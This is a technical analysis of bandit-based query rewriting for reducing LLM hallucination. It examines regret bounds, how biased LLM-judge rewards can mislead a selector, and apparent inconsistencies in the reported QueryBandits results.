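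This method was developed for problems with far more arms than features, such as recommending news articles. A rewrite selector has only five arms (N) but 85 weights (d), so an algorithm that ignores the context has a much smaller regret bound. For 1,050 queries (T), √(NT) is about 72, while d√T is about 2,750. However, the smaller bound uses a weaker benchmark, because it measures regret only against the best fixed rewrite.

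Errors in the linear formula don't always matter, because the algorithm needs only to rank the rewrites correctly. If the formula predicts 90% success for Expand and 50% for Simplify when the true rates are 70% and 60%, the algorithm still chooses the better rewrite. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) reviews work on misspecified bandits. In most of the results it covers, regret grows in proportion to T, but in some recent ones it grows more slowly because the errors are small enough. To use such a result, an operator would need evidence about the errors, which could come from comparing predicted and actual success rates for common combinations of tags.

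### When the model changes

The proof for UCB1 requires each arm's expected reward to stay the same throughout the run. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer show that individual rewards may depend on one another as long as this holds, and they leave changing expected rewards to future work. An update to the answering model can break the assumption by changing an arm's expected reward.

Suppose Paraphrase is right 70% of the time and Simplify 60% for the first 50,000 queries. The provider then updates the model, and Paraphrase falls to 50% while Simplify stays at 60%. An algorithm that compares simple averages and had used Paraphrase for nearly every query would need about 50,000 more uses before Paraphrase's average fell to 60%. By then it would have about 5,000 fewer correct answers than if it had switched to Simplify at the update. UCB1 would return to Simplify sooner because of its uncertainty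 bonus, but its averages would still count old results as much as new ones.

EXP3's bound still holds after the update, but its benchmark, the best single rewrite, becomes less useful. Over all 100,000 queries, Paraphrase and Simplify would each give 60,000 correct answers. Using Paraphrase before the update and Simplify afterwards would give 65,000. An algorithm could therefore have zero regret against the best single rewrite and still give 5,000 fewer correct answers than switching at the update.

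For the EXP3 variant whose benchmark can switch arms, Auer and colleagues prove a regret bound that grows with √(SKT ln(KT)), where S is roughly the maximum number of switches the benchmark may make. Allowing four times as many switches roughly doubles the bound. As S approaches T, the bound becomes too large to be informative, so this approach can't produce a guarantee against the per-query oracle.

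A simpler option for an operator who knows when the model changes is to restart EXP3 at each update. In the example, each half of the run has 50,000 queries and, with five rewrites, a regret bound of about 1,663, which gives 3,326 for both halves. The expected number of correct answers is then at least 65,000 − 3,326, or about 61,700, compared with a guarantee of 60,000 − 2,352, or about 57,600, without a restart. An operator can control when the model changes by using a dated version, as Cho and colleagues did with GPT-4o, for as long as the provider keeps that version available.

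Cho and colleagues write that they don't assume the reward distribution stays fixed. This is consistent with EXP3's theory, but they also use LinUCB and Thompson sampling, whose usual guarantees require fixed weights. They add that bandit theory ensures that some policy minimises expected hallucination, as measured by their reward. This is a much weaker claim than a regret bound, because it doesn't show that any of their algorithms will find that policy.

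### When the program differs from the theorem

A regret bound applies only to the algorithm in its proof, with the settings that the proof requires. Cho and colleagues put "No-Regret Rewriting" in the subtitle of the 2025 version of their paper and use the phrase again in its conclusion. Both that version and the 2026 one refer readers to an appendix for regret bounds, but the appendices give update rules and a general outline of the procedure, with no bound. Some of the algorithms have guarantees proved elsewhere, so the omission would be minor if QueryBandits used the versions in those proofs, but at least two of its versions differ from them.

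The ε-greedy variant keeps its exploration rate at 10%. If the other rewrites are 10 percentage points less accurate than the best one, exploring them loses about 8 correct answers over 1,050 queries, which is hardly noticeable, but about 800 over 100,000. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer point out that a constant exploration rate makes regret grow in proportion to T, so this variant is not a no-regret learner.

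Lowering the exploration rate over time can solve the problem, and Cho and colleagues mention this option. The schedule that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer analyse has logarithmic regret, but the operator must know a lower bound on the gap between the best and second-best arms. With five rewrites and a gap of 0.1, their guarantee requires choosing purely at random for at least the first 2,500 queries, more than twice the length of a QueryBandits run. On such short runs, a constant exploration rate of 10% may well be the better practical choice, even though it rules out the claim of no regret.

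The follow-the-perturbed-leader variants have a more serious fault, which is that they omit importance weighting. In the earlier example, a rewrite with an average reward of 0.9 had a total reward of only 9, while one with an average of 0.6 had a total of 60, because the algorithm had used the better rewrite less often. If the Gumbel noise has a scale of 10 and these are the only two rewrites, the algorithm has about a 0.6% chance of choosing the better one for the next query. That chance keeps shrinking because each use of the leader adds an average of 0.6 to its lead.

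With some probability, the algorithm will therefore never return to the better rewrite and will lose 0.3 on every further query, so its expected regret grows in proportion to T. Guarantees for follow-the-perturbed-leader with limited feedback depend on the correction that these variants omit.

Tuning can also change an algorithm so that its regret proof no longer covers it. Cho and colleagues chose the learning rates and exploration settings by testing different values on separate validation data. Such tuning is reasonable and often necessary. For example, the amount of exploration in Agrawal and Goyal's proof for Thompson sampling would be far too high for a problem of this size.

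EXP3's bound is less restrictive because it holds for any γ above 0 and up to 1, but a γ that suits a short run can be poor for a long one. With γ = 0.1 and five rewrites, the bound for 1,050 queries is about 261, close to the minimum of 241 that the best γ would give. For 100,000 queries, the bound is about 17,260, more than seven times the minimum for that many queries, because a fixed γ, like a fixed ε, keeps the algorithm exploring permanently.

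### Averages and rare queries

Even a correct and tight bound limits only the total regret over many queries. It doesn't show which answers are wrong, and the errors could still fall mainly on one kind of query.

Suppose that 2% of queries contain a negation, as in "Which of these medicines should not be taken with alcohol?", and that Simplify sometimes drops the "not". The table gives the success rates of two rewrites. The other three do worse on both kinds of query.

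| Rewrite | Queries without negation (98%) | Queries with negation (2%) | All queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplify | 80% | 20% | 78.8% |
| Paraphrase | 76% | 70% | 75.9% |

Simplify is the best fixed arm, so an algorithm that always uses it has zero regret against that benchmark. Of 10,000 queries, 200 contain a negation, and the algorithm answers 40 of those correctly. It would have answered 140 correctly by paraphrasing. Its 392 additional correct answers on the other queries outnumber these 100 extra errors, but they don't help someone asking which medicine to avoid.

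A policy that paraphrases queries that contain a negation and simplifies the rest gets 79.8% right. Always simplifying has a regret of 0.01 per query against this policy, so an algorithm whose average regret tends to zero can't simplify every query forever. But the guarantee may not rule out always simplifying until after about two million queries. The policy is one of the 345 one-tag and constant rules described above, and EXP4's bound against the best of those doesn't fall below 0.01 per query until then.

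The general relationship is simple. If a group makes up a share s of the queries, and the selector does no better than the benchmark on the rest, then

average loss within the group ≤ average regret / s.

If a group makes up 2% of queries, an average regret of 0.001 still allows a loss of five percentage points within the group, and an average regret of 0.02 allows the selector to fail on every query in it. When regret is measured against the best fixed arm, it doesn't limit the loss within the group at all, because gains on common queries can cancel any loss on rare ones. In the example, regret was therefore zero although accuracy on negations was 50 points lower than it could have been.

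If the operator can identify an important group of queries in advance, a separate selector for that group gives a stronger guarantee. EXP3 with five rewrites needs about 22,000 queries to guarantee an average regret of at most 0.05. If 2% of queries contain a negation, about 22,000 of them arrive in the first 1.1 million queries overall. Getting the same guarantee for this group from EXP4's overall bound would take about 200 million queries overall.

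Both approaches assume that the context identifies the group. Negation is one of the 17 QueryBandits tags, but only about 21 queries in a run of 1,050 would have it, or roughly four per rewrite. No tag distinguishes medical questions from other specialist questions. If a rewrite did harm only on medical questions, every policy based on the tags would have to treat them like other queries with the same tags. An algorithm could then match the best of these policies exactly and still harm the same users indefinitely.

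## Choosing a reward that tracks correctness

The regret bounds in the previous section assumed that the reward measures correctness exactly. In practice, the algorithm usually learns from a proxy reward, a number that stands in for correctness, such as the verdict of an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's answers). The bounds then limit proxy regret, the proxy reward lost relative to the benchmark, but true regret, the number of correct answers lost, can be much larger.

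### From proxy regret to true regret

Let μ(a) be the true accuracy of rewrite a and m(a) its mean proxy reward, and suppose that the two differ by at most ε for every rewrite. Let a\* be the most accurate rewrite, m\* the highest mean proxy reward of any rewrite, and a_t the rewrite that the algorithm uses on query t. Then:

1. μ(a\*) ≤ m(a\*) + ε, because the proxy underrates the best rewrite by at most ε.
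2. m(a\*) ≤ m\*, because no rewrite has a higher mean proxy reward than m\*.
3. μ(a_t) ≥ m(a_t) − ε, because the proxy overrates the chosen rewrite by at most ε.

Together, these give μ(a\*) − μ(a_t) ≤ m\* − m(a_t) + 2ε. Adding this up over T queries gives

true regret ≤ proxy regret + 2εT.

With a no-regret algorithm, proxy regret per query tends to zero, but the second term stays at 2ε per query however long the selector runs. If ε is 0.02, the guarantee allows a loss of four correct answers per 100 queries. EXP3's regret bound for five rewrites and 100,000 queries is about 0.024 per query, and a proxy that is off by 1.2 percentage points can add the same amount again.

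The bound is too pessimistic when the proxy makes the same error on every rewrite. If a judge overrates all of them by 10 points, the bound allows a loss of 20 points, although the ranking is unchanged and a perfect learner loses nothing. A sharper version uses the error d(a) = m(a) − μ(a) of each rewrite:

true regret ≤ proxy regret + (d_max − d_min)·T.

Any error that all rewrites share cancels in the subtraction, and only differences between rewrites remain.

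A judge can also have the same error rates for every rewrite. If it accepts a share s of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, then

m(a) = s·μ(a) + f·(1 − μ(a)) = f + (s − f)·μ(a).

As long as s is larger than f, the ranking is right and the judge only shrinks the differences. With s = 95% and f = 20%, a 10-point gap between two rewrites is measured as 7.5 points, and a proxy regret of 30 means 40 lost correct answers. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about testing changes to AI products. A judge that is equally accurate on the old and new versions only rescales the measured effect of a change, but one whose accuracy differs between them can reverse its sign. More data doesn't fix this, because it only makes the biased estimate more precise.

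### When the judge favours the worse rewrite

The table shows such a reversal with two rewrites and a judge that accepts every correct answer.

| Rewrite | True accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Mean proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% | 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.810 |
| B | 78% | 20% | 0.78 + 0.22 × 0.20 = 0.824 |

A perfect learner settles on B. Its proxy regret is then zero, but it gives two fewer correct answers per 100 queries than it would with A, or 2,000 fewer over 100,000 queries. A selector that always used A would appear to have a regret of 1,400 over the same 100,000 queries. An operator who trusted the judge would also believe that the system using B was right 82.4% of the time, when its accuracy was 78%.

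The order reverses once the judge accepts more than about 13.6% of B's wrong answers. If B were right 79.5% of the time, about 7.3% would be enough. A slight bias towards one rewrite is therefore most likely to reverse the order when the rewrites are nearly equal in accuracy, which is also when choosing the worse one lowers accuracy least.

Rewrites can affect a judge's error rates by changing the style of the answers. A more detailed question may lead to a longer answer. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested how eight judges reacted to harmless padding. Its measure of verbosity bias was 0.547 for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and about 0.13 for much stronger MiniMax models. If Expand produces wordier answers than Simplify, a judge with this bias will accept more of Expand's errors.

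### The QueryBandits reward

QueryBandits combines three scores into one reward between 0 and 1:

reward = 0.6 × judge + 0.3 × fuzzy match + 0.1 × BLEU-1.

The judge, based on GPT-4o, gives 1 if the answer agrees with a reference answer and 0 otherwise. The fuzzy match measures how similar the two texts are. BLEU-1 is the share of the answer's words that also appear in the reference. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1 and "The capital of France is Paris" scores one sixth.

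An answer the judge accepts gets at least 0.6, and one it rejects gets at most 0.4. The text scores therefore can't raise a rejected answer above an accepted one, but they can change which rewrite has the higher average. Suppose the judge makes no mistakes. Paraphrase is right 76% of the time and Expand 80%, but Expand's correct answers are wordier and earn 0.88 on average, compared with 0.95 for Paraphrase's. If wrong answers earn 0.2 with both rewrites, the mean rewards are 0.770 for Paraphrase and 0.744 for Expand. A learner would settle on Paraphrase and lose four percentage points of accuracy.

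Cho and colleagues include the text scores for two reasons. They say the judge's almost binary reward hurts the balance between exploration and exploitation, and they want the reward to reflect near misses. The first reason is weak, because Thompson sampling, EXP3 and LinUCB can all learn from rewards of 0 and 1. As for near misses, a wrong answer may share nearly every word with the reference, for example if it gives 1988 instead of 1989.

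Cho and colleagues validated the reward against human labels on 1,000 answers and reported an ROC-AUC of about 0.973. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher reward than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result changed by less than 0.5% when they raised or lowered the judge's weight by 0.2, and it fell steadily as they gave BLEU-1 more weight.

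They also compared the verdicts of five judges on 1,000 queries. Pairs of judges agreed on about 90% of verdicts on average, ranging from 81% for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 nano to 96% for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. All five are OpenAI models, so they may share many errors, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated models would be.

### Why a high AUC is not enough

An AUC over all answers together doesn't show whether the reward is biased toward one rewrite. Suppose rewrite A is right 80% of the time and rewrite B 79%, and a judge accepts every correct answer, 1% of A's wrong answers and 10% of B's. With equal numbers of answers from both, the judge's AUC is about 0.972, almost the same as the QueryBandits figure. But the mean rewards are 0.802 for A and 0.811 for B, so a learner picks the worse rewrite. A judge that accepts 20% of the wrong answers from either rewrite has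 a lower AUC, 0.90, but gives A the higher mean reward.

Operators should therefore measure the judge's error separately for each rewrite, which takes many more labels. Splitting 1,000 labelled answers among five rewrites leaves 200 for each. In the original reversal example, the judge overrates B by 3.4 points more than it overrates A, and with 200 answers each, the standard error of that difference is about 1.6 points. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 2,100 labelled answers per rewrite.

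A judge's overall agreement with reference scores can also come mostly from differences between questions. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from recognising which prompts tended to have good or bad answers, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to one prompt. Picking the answer with the highest score captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over random choice.

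GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in about two thirds of pairs, which was part of the problem. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, asking it to compare the two answers directly raised the captured improvement from 21% to 61%. Ties and random mistakes harm a bandit algorithm less because it averages many rewards before settling on a rewrite.

### Rewards without a reference answer

All three parts of the QueryBandits reward need a reference answer, which a live query usually lacks. The AUC of 0.973 therefore doesn't apply to a judge that is given only the question and the answer. Such a judge must have learned the fact in training or look it up. If it has learned the same false claim as the answering model, it will mark the wrong answer as correct.

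Recent studies have found considerable bias even in strong judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 kinds of bias, including those from length, claimed authority and an assertive tone. Most judges were severely affected by many of them, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained highly susceptible to several. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, swapping the order of two answers changed 14.7% of MiniMax-M2.7's verdicts. Randomising the order is an easy way to avoid that error, but it doesn't remove a preference for long answers.

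Judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more of them. The same study gives a formula for the accuracy of a majority vote when errors are correlated. For five judges that are each right 80% of the time, the formula gives 94% if their errors are independent, but only 82% if the correlation is 0.5.

An operator can correct for a judge's errors with human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses them to estimate how often the judge accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones. In the notation above, the corrected accuracy is

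(m − f) / (s − f).

In the reversal example, correcting each rewrite's score with its own error rate recovers the true accuracies, 80% for A and 78% for B. But if the operator estimates a single error rate from equal numbers of answers from both, f is about 12.9%, and the corrected figures are 78.2% for A and 79.8% for B. These look more plausible than the raw scores, but B is still wrongly ahead of A.

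If Expand's answers are longer and score higher, the judge's scores alone can't show whether the answers are better or the judge is rewarding their length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) points out that measurement theorists have long recognised this kind of impossibility, but that people still correct judges' scores as if they had estimated the size of the bias.

The judge's own prompt is another source of error. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that unbalanced examples of accepted and rejected answers could inflate measured accuracy but not lower it. A judge prompt that affects every rewrite's answers in the same way does little harm to a bandit algorithm. But if the operator changes the judge or its prompt during a run, rewrites that the algorithm used mostly before the change will have rewards on a different scale from those it used mostly afterwards, which can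 make some rewrites look better than others when they aren't.

User ratings need no judge, but people who ask a factual question often can't tell whether the answer is true. Ratings are more useful when users can test the answer, for example by running code. The users who leave ratings may also be unrepresentative. If people complain only about errors they notice, a rewrite that makes errors less obvious will earn a higher reward.

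Self-consistency uses agreement among several answers to the same query as the reward. Cho and colleagues cite test-time reinforcement learning, a 2025 method of this kind, as evidence that even noisy signals the model generates itself can guide learning. But a model can give the same wrong answer every time. A rewrite can also raise agreement just by resolving an ambiguity. For the question about integers between 6 and 74/5, a rewrite that includes 6 and one that excludes it could both receive the maximum reward, whichever range the user meant.

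Delayed checks use later evidence of whether the answer was right or useful, such as a test result or an expert's review. Schultzberg gives the example of a customer-support agent that succeeds if it solves the problem without handing it to a human and the customer doesn't get in touch again within seven days. Such outcomes are closer to what the operator wants, though customers who give up also don't get back in touch. Quick scores may predict these outcomes poorly. In 183 past experiments from the website Upworthy, Schultzberg found only a weak relationship between a change's effect on a quick evaluation and its effect on real users, even though both were measured precisely.

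Waiting for an outcome slows learning but doesn't prevent it. ParetoBandit, a system discussed below, stores a prompt's features when it makes its choice, so it can still use a reward that arrives hours later. An operator can use a judge for most answers and delayed outcomes for a random sample. The sample would also show whether the judge's errors changed over time.

### Credit for "I don't know"

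A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else gives a false answer the same score as "I don't know". A model then gains by guessing, since a guess is sometimes correct. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models hallucinate because standard training and tests reward guessing in this way. A rewrite selector can make this worse by favouring rewrites that discourage the model from admitting uncertainty.

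When Faghih and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo answer with the help of several paraphrases, it gave about 3 more correct answers per 100 questions, but also about 29 more wrong ones. This method scores higher than the original if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, but lower if more than about 0.11 points are deducted for each wrong answer.

The QueryBandits reward can even be higher for a wrong answer than for "I don't know". If the reference is "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989", the answer "The Berlin Wall fell in 1988" gets 0 from the judge but close to 0.4 from the text scores. "I don't know" shares no words with the reference, so it gets much less. This probably had little effect in the QueryBandits tests, because GPT-4o had already answered those questions correctly in their original wording, but it would matter for questions the model can't answer.

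A simple remedy is to give a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −p for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability c of being right, its expected reward for answering is c − p(1 − c), which is positive only if c is above p/(1 + p). This threshold is 50% when p = 1 and 90% when p = 9. For algorithms that need rewards between 0 and 1, the operator can add p to each reward and divide by 1 + p. With p = 1, a correct answer then earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0.5 and a wrong answer earns 0.

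Regret measured in this reward no longer equals the number of correct answers lost, so the operator should report correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. The judge also needs to identify abstentions reliably. If it labels a hedged wrong answer as "I don't know", the learner will favour rewrites that produce hedging.

### Optimising against an imperfect judge

The harder a system optimises an imperfect reward, the more it can exploit the reward's errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton demonstrated this in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimised a language model's answers against a small reward model, the small reward model's score kept rising, but the large one's rose at first and then fell.

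A selector with five fixed rewrites has far less freedom. It can't invent answers that the judge will score highly, and the bound above limits the damage. Landesberg's experiment was also a mild case, with a fixed judge and one choice among four answers. The judge was weak, but following it was somewhat better than choosing at random.

A selector that uses context can exploit the judge's errors more, because it can choose a rewrite just for the queries where the judge overrates it. Suppose half of all queries are on specialist topics. Suppose also that the judge rates Paraphrase accurately but overrates Expand by five points on specialist queries and underrates it by five points on the rest.

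| Rewrite and query type | True accuracy | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, specialist | 72% | 0.72 |
| Paraphrase, other | 70% | 0.70 |
| Expand, specialist | 70% | 0.75 |
| Expand, other | 68% | 0.63 |

The judge's errors on Expand cancel on average, so an algorithm without context correctly picks Paraphrase for every query and gets 71% right. A contextual algorithm uses Expand for specialist queries, which raises the mean proxy reward from 0.71 to 0.725 but lowers accuracy from 71% to 70%. For the 2εT bound to hold against the best contextual policy, the proxy must be within ε of the true accuracy for every rewrite in every context, not just on average.

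Adding more candidates also increases the risk. Suppose several rewrites are equally accurate and a judge's errors on them vary independently with a standard deviation of two points. The highest-scoring rewrite is then overrated by about 2.3 points on average with five candidates and about 4.5 points with 50. A system that keeps generating new rewrites and retaining the highest-scoring ones therefore needs a more accurate reward than one that chooses from a short fixed list.

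### Combining a cheap judge with costly checks

Multi-fidelity bandit algorithms choose how to check an answer as well as which arm to use. In *Beyond Static Bias*, Lu, Hong and colleagues (2026) study a case with two sources of rewards. The first uses few resources and becomes more accurate with use, while the second uses more resources but is right on average. Their algorithm, TACC, estimates each arm's true value from both sources. It widens the first estimate's margin of error by a known limit on that source's bias.

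Each source gives an upper limit on the arm's value. TACC takes the lower of the two limits and picks the arm for which this figure is highest. It then decides how to check the result:

1. It uses the cheap source until the sampling error falls below a threshold.
2. It continues with the cheap source for a limited number of further checks if they would reduce the possible bias enough.
3. Otherwise, it pays for the expensive check.

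The algorithm can therefore drop a clearly worse rewrite using judge scores alone and keep verified answers for rewrites that are close. In the reversal example, A and B differ by two points, so a judge whose error may be as large as 4.4 points could never show which is better. Separating them by two standard errors would take about 3,300 verified answers per rewrite.

Lu and colleagues' main judge experiment had four arms, each a way of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An expensive check compared the decision with the known label and cost 500 times as much as a cheap one, so the budget of 128,000 cheap checks covered only 256 expensive ones. TACC's average regret was 4,023, which was 1,060 lower than the 5,083 for UCB with expensive checks only. A paired comparison of the same methods gives TACC a smaller advantage of about 619, with a 95%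 interval from 12 to 1,227, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The cheap judge in this experiment was simulated. Its error shrank with use but never fell below five points of bias, shared equally by every arm. A shared bias doesn't change the ranking, so the experiment hardly tests the lasting bias towards particular arms that causes a reversal. TACC also received a valid limit on the judge's error, which a real operator would have to estimate from labelled answers.

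Lu and colleagues then trained real judges on between 32 and 8,192 examples. As the number grew from 1,024 to 8,192, the judges' accuracy on individual answers rose from 63% to 76%, but the average gap between their scores for an arm and its true accuracy stayed at three to four points. A judge can therefore get better at marking individual answers without getting better at estimating each arm's accuracy.

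With these judges, TACC again did better than expensive checks alone, but using only the cheap judge did better still, even though its error on a single arm was as large as about six points, more than the five-point range of the arms' true accuracies. The 2εT bound would have held for any choice of arm, so a weak guarantee doesn't prove that a judge will mislead the learner.

Lu and colleagues multiply each loss by the cost of the check, so using a bad arm counts 500 times as much when the algorithm checks the result. This suits tests before launch, where checking uses up the budget. In live use, a wrong answer harms the user equally whether or not anyone checks it, so an operator should count the correct answers lost to bad arms separately from the cost of checking.

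### Repeating the run with another judge

An operator can also test how much the learned choices depend on one judge. Taberner-Miller (2026), in *ParetoBandit*, did this for a LinUCB-based system that chooses among the language models Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 8B. The original judge, DeepSeek-R1, scored answers on reasoning, instruction-following and communication. Taberner-Miller had GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet score the same answers to 2,000 prompts.

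All three judges gave Gemini the highest average score, followed by Mistral and Llama. On individual prompts, however, the other two judges agreed with R1 on the best model only about half the time. The table shows the average reward from always using Gemini, using the model R1 scored highest for each prompt, and using the model the scoring judge itself scored highest for each prompt.

| Scoring judge | Always Gemini | R1's favourite | Own favourite |
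|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.935 | 0.966 | 0.966 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.979 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.928 | 0.923 | 0.948 |

Taberner-Miller emphasises that R1's choices earned at least 97.4% of the best possible reward under the other judges. But always using Gemini earned even more under those judges. Choosing a model for each prompt gained 0.031 over always using Gemini by R1's scores, but lost 0.009 and 0.005 by the other judges' scores. Near-ties may explain part of this, since R1's scores for the three models were within 0.05 of each other on 30% of prompts. The result still suggests that a selector can learn both an average ranking that holds across judges and prompt-by-prompt preferences that do not hold across them.

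Taberner-Miller also retrained the bandit algorithm from scratch with each judge. Its regret was 52% to 61% lower than that of random choice, so the algorithm can learn from different judges. But each run measured regret in its own judge's scores, so these results can't establish whether the judges are right. Taberner-Miller leaves the comparison with human preferences to future work. Random choice is a weak benchmark. Judging by the average scores, always using Gemini would have had lower regret than the algorithm under all three judges (about 41, 20 and 27, compared with 51, 33 and 38).

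The same test would work for rewrites. It requires an answer to every test query under every rewrite, because the algorithm will choose different rewrites when the rewards change. Five rewrites and 1,050 queries produce 5,250 answers, which the operator can store and rescore with any judge. If the preferred rewrite changes with the judge, the operator needs human labels to find out which choice is right. Judges that prefer the same rewrite may still share a bias, so the most informative second judge is one likely to make different mistakes, such as a system that looks up each claim instead of relying on another model's impression of the answer.

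## What the QueryBandits experiments show

Cho and colleagues report that QueryBandits raised average accuracy from 68.1% to 76.6%, which would be a large gain for a method that changes only the wording of a question. But the accuracy and regret figures in the 2026 version of their paper contradict each other, and the simplest way to reconcile them leaves no gain.

### Questions and comparisons

The experiments cover 13 question-answering benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, MMLU and ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. Three of the benchmarks appear in two formats, such as with and without answer options, which makes 16 scenarios. In each scenario, Cho and colleagues ran nine bandit algorithms, the five fixed rewrites and the no-rewrite baseline on about 1,050 queries each. GPT-4o generated all of the roughly 252,000 answers. TruthfulQA has too few questions for a full run, so its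 runs repeat some.

Cho and colleagues built on the method of Watson and colleagues to select questions. They kept a question only if GPT-4o answered the original wording correctly and failed on one to three of five rewordings. They used an LLM judge and measures of word overlap to check that the rewordings differed from the original in words but not in meaning. The selector then received one of the rewordings as the incoming query instead of the original.

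GPT-4o can therefore answer every question in the test, since the original wording and at least two of the five rewordings work. It answers a randomly chosen rewording correctly between 40% and 80% of the time, depending on how many of the five fail. The no-rewrite baseline starts from such a rewording, which leaves more room for improvement than ordinary queries would.

However, rewriting doesn't necessarily help in this set-up. Paraphrasing a query that is already a paraphrase produces another paraphrase, which may be no more likely to work than the first. In the published results, always paraphrasing scores almost the same as never rewriting.

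### The reported results

Cho and colleagues use three main measures. The first is regret against the per-query oracle. The win rate is the share of queries on which a policy's reward is strictly higher than the baseline's. The third measure, exploration-adjusted reward, adds a bonus to the reward r_t on each query:

adjusted reward = Σ (r_t + 0.1·H_t).

H_t is the entropy of the algorithm's choices so far, scaled to range from 0 if it has always used the same rewrite to 1 if it has used all five equally often. The bonus is therefore at most 0.1 per query, or 105 over 1,050 queries, and is always 0 for a fixed rewrite.

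The table gives the published totals for some of the policies. The sums in the fourth column are not in the paper.

| Policy | Adjusted reward | Regret | Sum | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling with context | 819.04 | 135.84 | 954.88 | 87.5% |
| LinUCB | 818.60 | 136.12 | 954.72 | 86.9% |
| EXP3 without context | 797.47 | 157.31 | 954.78 | 86.5% |
| Thompson sampling without context | 754.66 | 200.18 | 954.84 | 81.7% |
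| Always Paraphrase | 732.39 | 222.56 | 954.95 | 44.9% |
| Always Simplify | 730.13 | 224.42 | 954.55 | 50.1% |
| Always Expand | 639.25 | 315.71 | 954.96 | 27.2% |
| No rewrite | 729.20 | 225.85 | 955.05 | – |

Cho and colleagues also state that Thompson sampling outperforms Paraphrase by 42.6% and Expand by 60.3%. These figures are percentage-point differences between win rates (87.5 − 44.9 and 87.5 − 27.2) and do not directly measure accuracy. In the 2025 version, they claim "an order-of-magnitude less cumulative regret" than fixed rewrites or no rewriting, but a cumulative regret of 135.84 is only about 40% less than 225.85.

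The 2025 version contains identical rewards, regrets and win rates. The 2026 version adds accuracy for each of the 16 scenarios, with Thompson sampling ahead in eight and the LinUCB family in the other eight. It also adds a table of average regret per query, in which never rewriting has less regret than contextual Thompson sampling. The two new tables rank these two policies in opposite orders, although a policy with less regret against the same oracle should also earn more reward.

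### Adding accuracy to regret

A policy's average reward plus its average regret equals the oracle's average reward, which doesn't depend on the policy. So if accuracy and regret use the same score, their sum must be the same for every policy in a scenario.

For the fixed policies, reported accuracy and regret add up to the same total. On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, that total is 0.911 without rewriting (0.816 + 0.095), with Paraphrase (0.813 + 0.098) and with Expand (0.731 + 0.180). This suggests that the reported accuracy is the average of the score used for regret. The paper defines that score as the composite reward, which includes partial credit for similar wording, rather than the share of correct answers.

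For contextual Thompson sampling, the sum on ARC-Challenge is 0.884 + 0.121 = 1.005. This is 0.094 too high, and it is impossible under the paper's definitions because the oracle's average reward can't exceed 1. The sum is too high by 0.086 to 0.099 in all 16 scenarios, five of which are shown in the table.

| Scenario | No rewrite: accuracy + regret | Thompson sampling: accuracy + regret | Excess |
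|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.808 + 0.103 = 0.911 | 0.895 + 0.115 = 1.010 | 0.099 |
| BoolQ | 0.547 + 0.219 = 0.766 | 0.673 + 0.186 = 0.859 | 0.093 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.735 + 0.160 = 0.895 | 0.793 + 0.188 = 0.981 | 0.086 |
| SQuAD, free answers | 0.531 + 0.183 = 0.714 | 0.636 + 0.176 = 0.812 | 0.098 |
| WikiQA | 0.498 + 0.137 = 0.635 | 0.590 + 0.141 = 0.731 | 0.096 |

The excess most likely comes from the exploration bonus. The bonus is zero for fixed policies, whose sums agree. For learners it is at most 0.1, and the excess for contextual Thompson sampling is always slightly below that. According to Cho and colleagues, contextual learners typically use their most frequent rewrite for only about 25–30% of queries, and two or three others for 15–25% each. Shares of 28%, 22%, 20%, 17% and 13%, for example, would give a bonus of 0.098 per query.

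The excess also varies as a bonus would, since a learner that concentrates on one rewrite should receive a smaller bonus. On TruthfulQA with answer options, Simplify was clearly the best rewrite, and Thompson sampling without context has a reported accuracy of 88.7% and a regret of 0.084. Their sum exceeds that of the fixed policies by only 0.065, which is the bonus for using one rewrite on about 69% of queries and splitting the rest evenly. The smallest excess in the table is for OpenBookQA, where the rewrites differed most and avoiding the bad ones mattered most.

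The bonus could have entered the accuracy figures through the experiment's logs. Cho and colleagues describe the exploration-adjusted reward as "a correctness proxy" in the caption to the reward's validation against human labels. If the logs stored only this adjusted reward, averaging it would produce numbers like those in the accuracy table. Cho and colleagues don't say that their accuracy includes the bonus, so this is an inference from the published numbers.

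### Results that a selector without context can't reach

A second check doesn't depend on the regret figures. Basic EXP3 and Thompson sampling without context don't use the query to choose a rewrite, so within a scenario their expected reward is a weighted average of the fixed rewrites' expected rewards. Except by chance, their average reward can't be higher than that of the best fixed rewrite.

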